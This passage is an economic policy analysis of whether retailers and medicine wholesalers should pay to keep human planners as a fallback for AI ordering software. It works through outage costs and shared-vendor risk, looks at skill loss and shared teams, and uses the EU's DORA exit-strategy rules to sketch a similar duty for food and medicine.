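Suppose a grocer spends £2m a year to keep its planners trained. Each year there is a 5% chance of a serious outage, in which falling back on those planners would save the firm £30m and its customers and suppliers another £20m.

- Expected saving for the firm: 5% × £30m = £1.5m a year
- Expected saving for everyone: 5% × (£30m + £20m) = £2.5m a year

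The firm drops the fallback because it costs £0.5m a year more than it is expected to save the firm, even though the expected saving to society as a whole is £0.5m a year more than the cost. Paying for the fallback would make financial sense for the firm only if the chance of an outage were above 6.7% a year (2 ÷ 30), but it would benefit society overall at anything above 4% (2 ÷ 50).

The managers who decide whether to keep the fallback may value it even less. A manager who stays for four years has an 81% chance of seeing no outage (0.95⁴), and dropping the fallback saves £8m in that time. Insurance can weaken the incentive further. If an insurer covers 22% of the loss, about the share that M&S recovered, the fallback saves the firm only £23.4m in an outage, or about £1.2m in an average year. An insurer could correct this by charging less to firms that pass a test of their fallback.

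The fallback also has to work reliably. If an untested plan succeeds only three times in four, the expected saving to society as a whole falls from £2.5m to less than £1.9m, so even society would lose by spending £2m on it.

Adding up the losses is harder than the example suggests. If a customer finds no bread in one shop and buys it next door, the second shop gains the profit that the first one lost. Part of the firm's £30m may therefore not be a loss to society.

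That changes when an outage hits many firms at once, because the shop next door is empty too. Suppose 3 of the 5 percentage points of risk come from outages at this firm alone, and the other 2 from outages that hit most grocers. In a shared outage, customers and suppliers lose £80m for each firm instead of £20m. The expected saving for everyone is then:

3% × (£30m + £20m) + 2% × (£30m + £80m) = £3.7m a year

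If the firm's own loss is still £30m, its expected saving is still £1.5m. It might win customers by staying open while its rivals are shut, but the capacity of its depots would limit how many it could serve. Shared outages are a realistic risk because many large retailers use Blue Yonder's software.

### Could firms find the skill when they need it?

A firm without a fallback might hire planners again, but they would need months of practice, however much it paid them. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030, three quarters of the supply chain organisations that paused entry-level hiring in 2026 will pay premiums of more than 15% for early-career staff. For 21 planners on £40,000 each, a 15% premium is £126,000 a year, far less than the cost of a £30m outage. But the premium is mainly for skill with AI rather than the ability to order without it.

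*AI Debris* (2026) warns that removing an AI system does not restore the human abilities it displaced. It cites the AccComp study, so it adds little independent evidence, and AccComp's accountants did eventually improve. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion using a mathematical model. In the model, people need some existing ability to learn more, so they recover extremely slowly once their skill is close to zero. This could happen to an industry in which nobody can do the work any more, but a single firm can hire a teacher from elsewhere. The model also predicts that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of people's ability. The forgetting equation used earlier predicts that they keep much less, so such figures depend heavily on the model.

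Other firms may retain planning skills that one firm has lost. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model firms that decide how much work to give people whom AI usually outperforms. More reliable AI weakens the case for keeping people as a fallback, and a trained worker can take the skill to a rival. As a result, even if two firms are identical, one can train people while the other hires from the shared pool of trained workers.

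In this model, competition can encourage training as well as destroy skill. Workers prefer jobs that build valuable skills, so a firm that cannot offer higher pay may attract them by letting them practise. However, the firm would have most reason to do this for workers who are already skilled.

Customers might also reward firms that keep a fallback. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes research by Bauer in which preserved skill, together with legal liability, can signal competence in markets for expert services. A hospital could reasonably ask a medicine wholesaler for proof of its fallback, but shoppers are unlikely to ask the same of a shop where they buy milk.

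Firms could share the cost. If five grocers paid for one £2m team, each would spend £0.4m a year for an expected saving of up to £1.5m, so joining would be in each grocer's own interest. If their outages were independent, two or more would need the team in the same year only about 2.3% of the time. The arrangement would fail if all five rented their software from the same vendor and that software went down. The team would also need to know five different product ranges, and rivals may not want to share their sales records. Suppliers could provide some of the missing information, since a dairy knows roughly how much milk each customer usually takes.

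Replacing the software is often easier than rebuilding the skill to plan without it, and shoppers have no reason to care whether a person or a program ordered their bread. Morrisons built a new warehouse system after the Blue Yonder outage, and Lidl could return to its old one. Being able to switch systems protects a firm from a bad supplier, but not during the days or months before the replacement is ready.

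Some skills may not be worth keeping. If better software and a reliable standby cut the chance of a serious outage to 1% a year, the fallback in the example would save everyone only £0.5m a year and still cost £2m, so it would be sensible to drop it. People would still have to set the software's priorities, such as whether remote islands get food first, but they can do that without knowing how to calculate an order.

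### A legal duty to plan an exit

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support "critical or important functions" (*Chapter V*, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). The strategies must account for a supplier's possible failure or a decline in its service. Firms must document and test their exit plans, and identify another supplier or a way to bring the work in-house. They must also be able to end a contract that prevents the authorities from supervising them effectively.

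Such a rule answers part of the competition argument, because every bank in the EU bears the cost and none is at a disadvantage to a less careful EU rival. But it only requires banks to be able to leave a supplier, so a bank that can move its data to another automated system can comply even if none of its staff could do the work. The exit duty also doesn't cover software that a firm writes and runs itself, so it would exempt Amazon's buying system. A planned change of software supplier can take months, which is far too slow for fresh food.

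A counterpart for food or medicine would have to demand more:

- **Coverage of the task:** the duty should apply to ordering and allocation, whether the firm rents its software or owns it.
- **A minimum service:** a grocer might have to get a short list of staples to shops with no competitor nearby within two days. A medicine wholesaler should rank products by the harm a shortage would do to patients, since a drug that few people take may be the hardest to do without.
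- **Usable records:** the firm should keep recent sales, stock and supplier details outside its main network, in a form that staff can read without the usual software.
- **A live test:** once a year, staff should supply part of the range through the fallback, with real suppliers, and report availability and waste to the regulator.
- **A check for shared suppliers:** regulators should find out how many firms rely on the same software and rehearse its failure with all of them together, because no single firm can see that risk.

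The rule need not require planners. A firm could instead use a standby system or a shared team that passed the test. In the fallback example, the duty would cost the firm £0.5m a year after its own expected savings and give customers and suppliers an expected benefit of £1m.

A fixed cost of £2m would ruin a small chain, so the requirements should depend on a firm's size and on whether its customers can shop elsewhere. A village shopkeeper who still orders by phone would probably meet the requirements already.
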